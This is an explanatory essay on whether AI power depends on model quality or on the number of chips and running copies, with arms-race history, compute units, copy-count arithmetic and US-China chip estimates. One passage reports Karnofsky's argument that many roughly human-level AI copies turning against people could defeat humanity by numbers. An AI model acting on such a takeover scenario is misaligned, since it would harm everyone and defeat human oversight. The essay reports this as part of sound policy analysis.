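# Is AI advantage partly a matter of numbers? Inference compute, model copies and limits on installed chips

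## Counting weapons, training a model and running it

AI models run on specialised computer chips. A government or company that wants to get ahead of its rivals in AI can build a more capable model, or it can buy more chips and get more work out of the model it already has. People disagree about how much advantage extra chips give on their own. If two states have the same model but one has ten times as many chips to run it on, both will get equally good answers to a single short question. But the state with more chips can use the model on ten times as many problems at once, or let it work much longer on the hard ones, and that might matter a great deal if the work is finding software flaws or planning experiments.

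The answer matters for arms control. Nuclear treaties capped warheads, which inspectors could count. If a large part of AI power comes from numbers, a limit on chips might work in a similar way. The chip count would then be a proxy, something countable that an agreement limits in place of what its parties worry about. But if nearly all the power comes from the quality of the model, a limit on chips could fail to limit that power.

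### Quantitative and qualitative arms races

Strategists debated the quality and number of weapons long before AI chips existed. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fear. A state can compete quantitatively, by adding more of the weapons it already has, or qualitatively, by replacing them with a new and more effective kind. Most races involve both.

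The battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War began with a qualitative change and then became quantitative. In 1904 Sir John Fisher proposed that the Royal Navy build a ship that carried only big guns. This new type, the dreadnought, made every older battleship second-rate, which was awkward for Britain because it owned most of them. Fisher argued, correctly, that other navies were about to build such ships anyway. By Huntington's count, Britain had 63 of the older ships in 1908 and Germany 26, but Britain had authorised only twelve dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. Its lead had shrunk from well over two to one to four to three in the class that now mattered. Both countries then built more and more dreadnoughts. German strength peaked at 64 per cent of British strength in 1911, and by 1912 the British lead was secure.

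Huntington argued that the more an arms race is about numbers, the more likely it is to end in war. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination wins. A state that falls well behind in numbers rarely catches up, and it may prefer to fight before it has lost the race. He compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. Scientists in separate laboratories tend to reach the same result at about the same time, so leads are short (by his count, the Soviet hydrogen weapon came ten months after the American one) and the rivals keep returning towards parity, which he considered safer.

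He also argued from cost. Building more and more weapons takes a growing share of a country's money and men, and a government has to rouse public support to get them. Replacing old weapons with new ones need not cost more. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though the dreadnought was introduced in those years.

When the Federation of American Scientists republished the essay in 1987, its editor added a table that sorts thirteen arms races since 1840 by type and outcome. Twelve of them were over by then. The results fit the thesis, since four of the six purely quantitative races ended in war, compared with one of the six that had a qualitative element. But four of the five wars are the Second World War, which the table counts once for each pair of rivals. The editor also suggested that the causation might run the other way, because a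 state that already means to fight wants more of the weapons it has now, while a state that expects years of peace can wait for research.

Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the US National War College, tried to make the terms "quantitative" and "qualitative" measurable. He called a race quantitative if armaments grew by at least 5 per cent a year for three years or more and the rival responded in kind, and qualitative if new kinds of weapon replaced the old about every five years. By these measures he found an intense quantitative race between the superpowers in 1949–53, a moderate one in 1961–68 and a shift towards quality. He gave the thesis qualified support, but noted that the French thinker Raymond Aron took the opposite view, that the qualitative race was the main threat to coexistence.

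Statistical work has mostly addressed the broader claim that arms races of any kind lead to war. Miller (2025) reviews a much-cited 1979 test by Michael Wallace, in which 23 of the 28 cases with an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 without. Critics objected, among other things, that Wallace never published his measure of an arms race. Susan Sample, in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the test with other scholars' measures and still found a positive link. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers had not yet established whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, instead classes a race as dangerous when a state's build-up is poorly suited to its security needs. There is decent evidence that arming and war go together, but the claim that competing in numbers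 is worse than competing in quality rests on only a handful of cases.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) applied the distinction to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. They suggested that states might well compete on the quantity of armed drones in swarms and of programs that search for software flaws. They argued that growing numbers tend to help the attacker at first, while there are still gaps in the defense to exploit, and the defender later, once those gaps have closed.

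### Training, inference and copies

A shipyard has to build every battleship separately, and the tenth costs nearly as much as the first. AI models are different because of how developers make them.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers. *Training* is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer's computers give the model some text and have it predict the next token (the unit of text it works in, about three quarters of an English word). They measure how far off the prediction was, then adjust the numbers so that the next prediction is slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training then strengthens whatever leads to correct solutions or useful answers. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

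*Inference* means running the finished model. The chips load the numbers in the model's file, compute one token from the text so far, add it to that text and repeat until the answer is complete. This doesn't change the numbers, so the developer has to train the model only once. After that, each task needs only the computation for its own tokens, a minute fraction of what the training took. The chips that did the training are then free to run the model repeatedly.

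A *copy* is one running instance of a model, working on its own task. Starting another copy requires room on the hardware but no new training. Many copies can share a chip, though a very large model may need several chips for a single copy. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in a longer paper for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, observe that the cost of one more copy of a program is often quite low and tends to fall with the price of computing power. But each running copy still needs computing power, so the number of chips limits how many can work at once.

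A state can also use its chips to run fewer copies and have each work longer on a task, so that it writes out more steps, tries more approaches and checks more of its work before answering. *Inference scaling* means getting better results from the same model by using more computation on the task.

In Huntington's terms, a better model is a qualitative advantage, and more copies of the same model, or more computation for each copy, are a quantitative one. Unlike battleships, which could not be used to build better battleships, AI chips can be used both to train models and to run them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, explains that training and inference consist mostly of calculations that can be done in parallel, and AI chips are built for such calculations. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses its computing power both to develop models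 and to serve around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

The natural thing to count in an agreement is therefore *installed compute*, the total computing capacity of the AI chips an actor has in place, whatever it uses them for.

### Two units for counting chips

Some chips are many times faster than others, so analysts usually convert chip counts into *H100-equivalents*. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, as The Decoder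 reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts still used the unit then, although the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

American export rules use *total processing performance*, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

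$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the formula weights each operation by bit length to make the rates comparable. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800.

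Sixteen H100s together perform $16 \times 990 = 15{,}840$ trillion operations per second. Multiplying that speed by the bit length, 16, converts it to a TPP of 253,440. A single H100 has a TPP of $990 \times 16 = 15{,}840$, which is the same number as the combined speed of all sixteen only because the example uses 16 chips and 16-bit operations.

Both units rate the hardware at its peak, and TPP uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. Neither measures how much useful work the chip does for a given model. A US rule of January 2026 on exports to China limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This suggests that regulators also don't think one number is enough to describe a chip.

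### Why an agreement would count chips

Huntington noticed that arms agreements that last five years or more generally restrict numbers. Governments have much more control over how many ships they build than over what scientists discover. He thought narrow agreements did best because each side could foresee how they would affect the balance. His example was the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which dealt only with capital ships, the largest warships.

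The case for counting hardware looks even stronger with AI, because the quality of software is so hard to observe. A model is a file that fits on a few disks. Two files of the same size can differ enormously in capability, and a developer can improve a model without any change visible to a satellite or an inspector at the gate. Even the developer learns what a new model can do largely by testing it.

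Chips are physical goods, and making, selling and installing them leaves traces in financial accounts. Epoch AI uses these traces to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Locating the machines is harder than estimating the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to identify more than 500 large systems, but estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of existing supercomputer capacity.

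Limiting numbers pushes competition into quality. Huntington expected this effect and welcomed it because he believed a qualitative race was safer. That is far from obvious for AI. If the main danger is a model much more capable than any rival's, a cap on chips could make matters worse by driving laboratories to find better algorithms. But developers also need chips to improve models, so a cap might slow the race in quality as well as the race in numbers.

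Which of these is right depends on where the advantage comes from, and there are three views on that. The first is that it comes from having the better model, because no number of copies of a weaker one can make up for what it is unable to do. The second is that it comes from running more copies for longer, at least between rivals whose models are close in ability, because more work gets done. The third is that the choice between copies and capability is a false one, because an owner can switch the same chips between the two.

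## The view that a better model decides the advantage

Some people think that the state with the best model will have the advantage, however many chips its rivals own. They give four reasons. AI is software, so counting machines leaves out the important part. Some tasks are too hard for a weaker model, no matter how many copies are running. A lead in quality may grow, because a better model helps build the next one. And a small secret project could overturn the balance, whereas a few secret warheads could not.

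Hardly anyone disputes that the quality of a model matters. This is easy to confuse with the claim that quantity does not matter, which is much harder to defend. If quality and quantity both matter, a limit on chips would still restrain part of a state's AI power, so the case against such a limit depends mostly on the claim that quantity does not matter.

### Software and hardware

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made an early version of the software argument in *The Algorithms of August*, a 2018 article for Foreign Policy. He wrote that earlier arms races had been about things like battleships and nuclear weapons, but "AI is software—not hardware". He thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine, and he expected many countries to develop algorithms for many different purposes.

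In a longer paper from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz gave the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American military drone that a pilot flies remotely. If an algorithm flew it instead, only the software would differ. The drone would look the same from the outside, so an inspector could not detect the change by counting Reapers.

James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that in earlier races people could tell who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, though the count didn't show whether a country could use more weapons effectively. He finds no such measure for AI, where selective use of statistics on research spending, business adoption and military systems can support any story. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, had the same difficulty measuring how much the United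 States was arming with AI. He noted that AI systems are harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles and used spending instead, which one estimate put at 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

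Programs are hard to count, but they run on chips, which an inspector can count. Horowitz wrote that the computers used for training are a different kind of hardware from a tank, "but it is hardware all the same", and that more complex algorithms need more of it. He expected the need to fall away after training, because running a finished algorithm takes much less computing power. That was reasonable for the narrow systems of 2018, but it is much less true of today's large language models, because a single copy can need several chips and a popular service needs an enormous number of copies.

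Lewis also argues that nobody can deny AI to a rival, because a country with slower chips can make up for it by using more of them together. If so, the number of chips matters, a concession he does not seem to intend. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* describes AI competition as resting on data, algorithms and computing power, and people compare countries by their computing power. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent.

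The software argument therefore shows that a chip count leaves out something important. But the count would be worthless only if hardware did not limit what a state could do with its software.

### Tasks that no number of weaker systems can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for a stronger argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises it, he distinguished three forms that an intelligence far beyond ours could take:

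- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at tasks that split into parts which its members can do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

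The guide compares this to baking, where one baker can outdo another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Extra chips make it possible to run more copies of a model, which is the collective kind of improvement. The threshold argument is that some tasks require a better model, and more copies can't substitute for one. A thousand chimpanzees can't prove a theorem that one mathematician can, and a thousand copies of a weak model may likewise fail at a problem that a stronger model solves on its first attempt.

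A little arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose each copy has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, the copies' attempts are independent, and somebody can recognise a right answer. The chance that at least one of $N$ copies succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$, the chance that one copy succeeds, is one in a thousand, then at least one of a thousand copies will succeed 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of five thousand will succeed 99 per cent of the time. If $p$ is zero, no number of copies helps. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the owner would need about a trillion attempts, which is impossible in practice. Real copies of one model also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests. And for some tasks, such as choosing a strategy for a war, nobody can pick out the right answer from a thousand candidates. Only experiments can show how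 many important tasks are like this.

But Bostrom's own account doesn't support the claim that quantity is irrelevant. He separates what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. The three forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach, but he thinks each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A large enough collective could therefore build the quality superintelligence it needed, though a rival that already had one could make use of the time this took.

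Human organisations are the closest available test of what numbers can do. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective form of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but he keeps the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. According to the reading guide, greater numbers help little with some tasks. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

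There is some evidence that a group can do better than its cleverest member's ability would suggest. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study that set groups to work on visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and checkers. A group's performance across these tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. But ordinary people can do all of these tasks, so the study provides no evidence about tasks that are too hard for any member of the group.

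Science might be a better example, though readers of the Bostrom guide disagreed about it in web comments and didn't settle the matter. One claimed, from four lists of important advances, that advances per scientist fell between 1800 and 2000 by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. The number of scientists rose by roughly the same factor, which would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing. Another reader, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that easy discoveries are made first. The measurements that won a Nobel Prize were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable experiment was extremely hard. This reader doubted that a scientific community as small as that of the 1700s could keep up today's rate of progress. If the second reader is right, numbers matter a great deal in research even though each extra person seems to contribute less.

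The threshold argument depends on quantity not mattering, but only for tasks above the threshold. The threshold must also lie between the two rivals' models. If both models can do a task, the side with more copies will do more of it, and if neither can, quality gives neither side an advantage. So the argument is strongest when one rival is far ahead and weakens as the models get closer.

### A lead that grows

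Even a small advantage in quality might become a large one. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the next chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his simple model of how an intelligent system improves:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply nearly all the effort. If the system later does much of the research itself, each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next one.

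If two projects follow exactly the same path two months apart, the follower stays two months behind however fast they progress, but faster progress widens the gap in capability. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 12 per cent more capable, and if it doubles once a month, the leader is four times as capable. For the follower to fall further behind in time as well, the leader must have another advantage, such as more researchers, more chips or discoveries that it keeps secret.

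Segal describes a future in which the gap does widen and middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union never catch up. He says this depends on AI being able to improve itself quickly and on a condition about quantity, that developing AI continues to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital.

The gap could also close if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because the leader would slow down first while the follower was still making the easier ones. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom's case for very fast growth was weak for a related reason. His argument relied partly on spare hardware and existing text that a new algorithm could exploit immediately. The reader wrote that these could give only a one-off boost and that developers had probably used them up already.

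The compounding argument depends only on model quality mattering. It is stronger if the number of copies matters too, because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its current model to help develop the next model.

### A small hidden project

If two states each have several thousand warheads and one hides ten more, the balance hardly changes, because the other can still retaliate. But a state with a hidden laboratory that finds a much better way to train models could soon have a better model than anyone else, while inspectors continued to report that its declared chips were in order.

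Horowitz comes close to this argument when he warns that states will find it hard to measure each other's progress in AI. They can't watch a rival improve an algorithm the way they can watch it build an aircraft carrier, so they will tend to assume the worst. That fear alone could wreck an agreement, because a state that suspects a hidden project has a reason to start one of its own.

But a great deal has to go right for the hidden laboratory. It has to find an improvement that the largest developers have missed, even though they have many more chips to experiment on. It has to keep the secret and train the new model on its few chips, although complex systems usually need a lot of hardware. The model, still running on those few chips, then has to accomplish enough to change the balance before anyone responds.

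Stealing a leading model would save the laboratory the training run. But the stolen model would be no better than the rival's own, and the rival would have far more chips to run it on.

This argument depends more than the other three on quantity not mattering. If the hidden project has one per cent of its rival's chips, it can run roughly one per cent as many copies of a similar-sized model. Its model must then be good enough to make up for being outnumbered a hundred to one. That could happen if the model had crossed an important threshold, but it is unlikely if the model is only somewhat better.

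In a more worrying version, the state declares its data centres and then secretly trains a new model in them. A cap on chips would limit the size of that project, but an inspector who only counted chips would never discover it.

### How long leads last

The main objection to this view is that rivals catch up quickly. Epoch AI has the best data on this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, so readers can see which model was ahead on any date.

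OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top place between then and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

These figures make leads look a little shorter than they were. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error or both models come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 before o1 replaced it, and together they kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. In August 2025, GPT-5 likewise took the lead from o3-pro, another OpenAI model.

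An agreement on chips would be between states, and leads between states have been even longer. The top model changes every few weeks, but Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

The lag between the leading models and the best *open-weight* models shows how soon a given level of ability becomes available to everybody. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so anyone with enough chips can run it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright rather than plausibly be as good. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025,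 found a lag of three months.

The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include unreleased models.

Still, a state that has chips but no leading laboratory can run a model that was close to the best available less than a year ago. Horowitz, who wrote the phrase about software and hardware, argued in 2018 that if leads in AI prove hard to sustain, advanced militaries will have systems of about the same quality and may look for an advantage in numbers again. He also expected swarms of cheap drones to threaten small fleets of expensive aircraft.

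He made an exception for systems that only armed forces use. An algorithm that coordinates a battle may have no civilian counterpart, so rivals would have nothing to buy or imitate. Leads in such systems could last much longer, and an index of commercial models can't measure them.

### Whether a short lead could be enough

People who think quality decides respond to the figures on short leads by arguing that a few weeks may be enough if the leader immediately uses them to gain a *decisive advantage*, one large enough to impose its will on its rivals. In what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes to days, so a project seven weeks ahead would finish before the next one had begun. In a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, the runner-up would be well into its own takeoff when the leader finished.

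Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this claim most forcefully. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence will give a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. A course page at Aalborg University calls his position one of the most hawkish mainstream views on AI governance.

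Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a state can gain a decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff. In his view, history shows that a large enough technological lead can provide one. If AI speeds up technological progress by a factor of 10, a lead of 3 years would be enough, and at a factor of 100, 0.3 years would be, because each equals about 30 years of progress at the old pace.

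Kokotajlo's lower figure is nearly four months. The median lead of a single model is about seven weeks, well short of that, but the average American lead over China is seven months, which exceeds it. However, his figures assume that progress has already become many times faster, and a lead that exists today might not survive that change. He also says his argument fails if discoveries leak to rivals ten times faster too. He sets out the opposing view that other projects will always be only slightly behind and that coalitions will form against whoever leads.

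A lead is also difficult to use, because armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. Horowitz recalls that Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy at first used the planes mainly as spotters for battleships. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won the Battle of France because it had worked out how to use them together. A government that received a better model would probably not reorganise its forces around it within seven weeks. Adoption might be faster in cyber operations, which need no new equipment in the field.

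The other difficulty is that a state with a shorter lead needs more chips. If it has seven weeks to search its rivals' software for flaws, it has to run many copies of its model at once, and with less time it would need even more. A strategy that relies on a brief lead therefore usually relies on the number of copies as well, unless the model can win with a few actions that only it can perform.

In a convincing case, someone would use a lead of weeks to gain something that outlasted the lead. For instance, a new model might find serious flaws that older models had missed even with much larger budgets, and its owner might exploit them before rivals could find and repair them. If a few copies of the model were enough to do this, its quality would explain the advantage, but if the owner had to run a hundred thousand copies, the advantage would also have depended on having the chips.

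It would also be evidence for this view if companies that used their best models for their own research began to stay ahead for longer. The index showed no sign of this up to June 2026. The longest lead on record is still the earliest, GPT-4's, which lasted almost a year before OpenAI's competitors overtook it. That is good evidence about models as capable as GPT-4, but weak evidence about models that could do most of a research laboratory's work.

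## The view that the number of running copies decides the advantage

When two rivals have models of similar ability, the one with more chips can run more copies, run each copy faster or let each one work longer. People who think this decides the advantage expect rivals' models to be close in ability most of the time, because good models spread within months. Chips spread much more slowly. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, says that people can copy software freely, but with hardware it matters how much they spend.

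Suppose two states use the same 100,000 programs and each wants to find the security flaws in them first. Their models are equally good, and one copy takes a day to check one program. If one state can run 100,000 copies and its rival only 10,000, the first finishes in a day and the rival in ten. The first state then has nine days to repair its own systems and exploit the flaws in its rival's.

### From hundreds of millions of copies to half a million

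Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He was writing about AI systems that turn against people, not competition between states. He thought that even systems with roughly human abilities could win, because there could be so many of them. Other writers had argued that AI would win by being far cleverer than we are.

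Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take $10^{30}$ FLOP to train and $10^{14}$ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $10^{16}$ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each with the computing power used for training. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could look for ways to run on less.

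Both inputs are adapted from a speculative report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation such an AI would need. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, starts instead from how developers train language models. Its author, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, imagined training a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time. Those chips could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, enough to run roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

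Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, brought the idea to a much wider audience in October 2024 with his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeated the estimate in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he said it matched the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared such a system to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. But he added that the copies might have to wait for the physical world, or for slower software, to respond.

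These estimates differ mostly because they assume training runs of different sizes. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Karnofsky assumed a run roughly a hundred thousand times larger.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

The calculation uses two rules of thumb. Let $N$ be the number of *active parameters*, the ones a model uses to compute a given token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.) Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOP. Training also requires computing how to adjust each parameter, which takes about another $4N$ FLOP per token. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ FLOP.

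If a cluster of chips did this in time $T$, it was performing $6ND/T$ operations per second. Dividing by the cost of writing one token shows how many tokens the same cluster can write each second:

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes more compute to run but the developer also needed a larger cluster to train it in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster can then generate $3 \times 15 \text{ trillion} / 8.64 \text{ million}$, or about 5.2 million tokens per second. If each copy generates 10 tokens per second, it produces about seven and a half words per second, while people typically read about five. At that speed the cluster can run about 520,000 copies.

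The number of copies a developer can run rises with the size of the training run. Developers generally train larger models on more text. If they increase both tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute, but generating each token takes only ten times as much. A cluster large enough to finish the training in the same time can therefore run ten times as many copies. As long as developers train models this way, a state that can train the best model can also run a great many copies of it.

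### Corrections to the number

Chips are usually less efficient at inference than at training, but the formula treats them as equally efficient. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. In inference, a copy has to finish one token before it can start the next, and the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Serving many copies together helps because the chips can fetch the parameters once for all of them. Even so, if a cluster reached 40 per cent of its peak speed in training but only 10 per cent in inference, the 520,000 copies would fall to 130,000.

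Each copy also takes up memory. The chips store intermediate results for every token the copy has read or written in what engineers call the KV-cache, so they don't have to compute them again. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the LessWrong forum, estimates that a 2025 model that reasons at length might write about 50,000 tokens for one request while keeping about 100,000 in its cache. He adds that Nvidia's older systems linked only eight chips closely enough to work as one, too few for the largest models. A newer design links 72. According to the Alignment Forum post, many of the world's chips have too little memory to run a very large model efficiently, but many chips unsuited to training such a model could still run it.

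Counting post-training, the further training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, would instead raise the estimated number of copies, because the $6ND$ rule leaves it out. If post-training doubled the total computation and the developer still finished in 100 days, the cluster must have been twice as powerful as the formula implies, so it could run twice as many copies.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published enough about its V3 model to test this. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The formula predicts that those chips could generate 9.5 million tokens per second. In a 2025 overview of the system that runs V3 and its sister model R1, DeepSeek reported that a machine with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens per second on average. At that rate, the training cluster, equivalent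 to 256 such machines, could have generated about 3.8 million tokens per second, or 40 per cent of the prediction. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the cluster could have run around 180,000 copies.

Even this figure is slightly too high, because DeepSeek uses separate machines to process users' input, and those generate no text. The low figure is also typical of inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the H800 has the same peak. DeepSeek's chips ran at about 7 per cent of that speed while generating text.

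If the 40 per cent figure held for the earlier example, 520,000 copies would become about 210,000. The formula's estimate is too high by a factor of two or more, but it is roughly the right order of magnitude. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the estimate should be reduced further when each copy has to think for a long time to do its work well.

These figures are for copies, and one copy is not necessarily worth one person. The Alignment Forum post expects that when AI first contributes more to AI research than people do, a token will on average be worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. The copies would make up for this by thinking for longer, splitting tasks into smaller pieces and generating many solutions to choose from. The author acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence.

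### How strategists use the argument

If two states run equally efficient models, the ratio of their copies equals the ratio of their chips. Strategists can therefore compare chips without knowing exactly how many copies either side could run.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares computing power to oil and steel because all three are scarce, economically and militarily useful, concentrated in a few places and possible to control. IAPS expects that chips might eventually convert directly into many kinds of intellectual work, as companies build AI agents that can act without supervision.

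It also answers the objection that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive. Some Chinese companies have concentrated on efficiency because they have fewer chips. But if having fewer chips were an advantage overall, companies would sell theirs and countries would put tariffs on imports. Instead, they are competing to buy them.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argues more directly that numbers matter. Discussing his report *Voltcraft* in an August 2026 interview with the newsletter Faster, Please!, he said that strong models are becoming more widely available and cheaper to run, but that a country that wants to use them at scale still needs huge numbers of devices that turn electricity into tokens. He thinks the contest will be about who can build and install computing power around the world. But he doesn't dismiss model quality. When the interviewer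 asked whether the race for the best model might be the one that really matters, Fedasiuk said he could imagine it and called the conclusion "kind of unavoidable".

Lennart Heim, a researcher who specialises in computing power, applied the argument to China in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. A model that used to answer in one second might take ten if it reasons first, and during that time other users can't use those chips. He asked whether China has enough chips to offer such models to large numbers of people. So a country could match its rival's best model but be unable to give most of its companies and agencies much use of it.

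The most prominent use of the argument is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. *2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of AI. It forecasts that if the United States tightens its export controls, the country will have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. This figure is a conditional forecast that Anthropic took from an outside study, though it is often quoted as a fact about today.

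In the paper, however, Anthropic's goal is a lead in quality. It wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and it considers the models' ability more important than how widely countries use them. It argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and then better models. Its main example is also about quality. Anthropic gave selected partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and the Firefox browser then had more security bugs fixed in one month than in all of 2025.

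The case for numbers appears in Anthropic's second scenario, in which China's models are slightly less capable than American ones. China makes up for this by using its models more, putting them to work faster across its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts in its favour.

Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument needs independent support. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Outsiders have at least estimated the numbers of chips.

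### American and Chinese computing power

Epoch AI has the most detailed independent estimates. Its *Geopolitics of AI* records an April 2026 estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. That would be about a third of the country's total, putting the total at roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. The five largest American owners had 71 per cent of these, or about 12 million, six times as many as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone had around 5 million.

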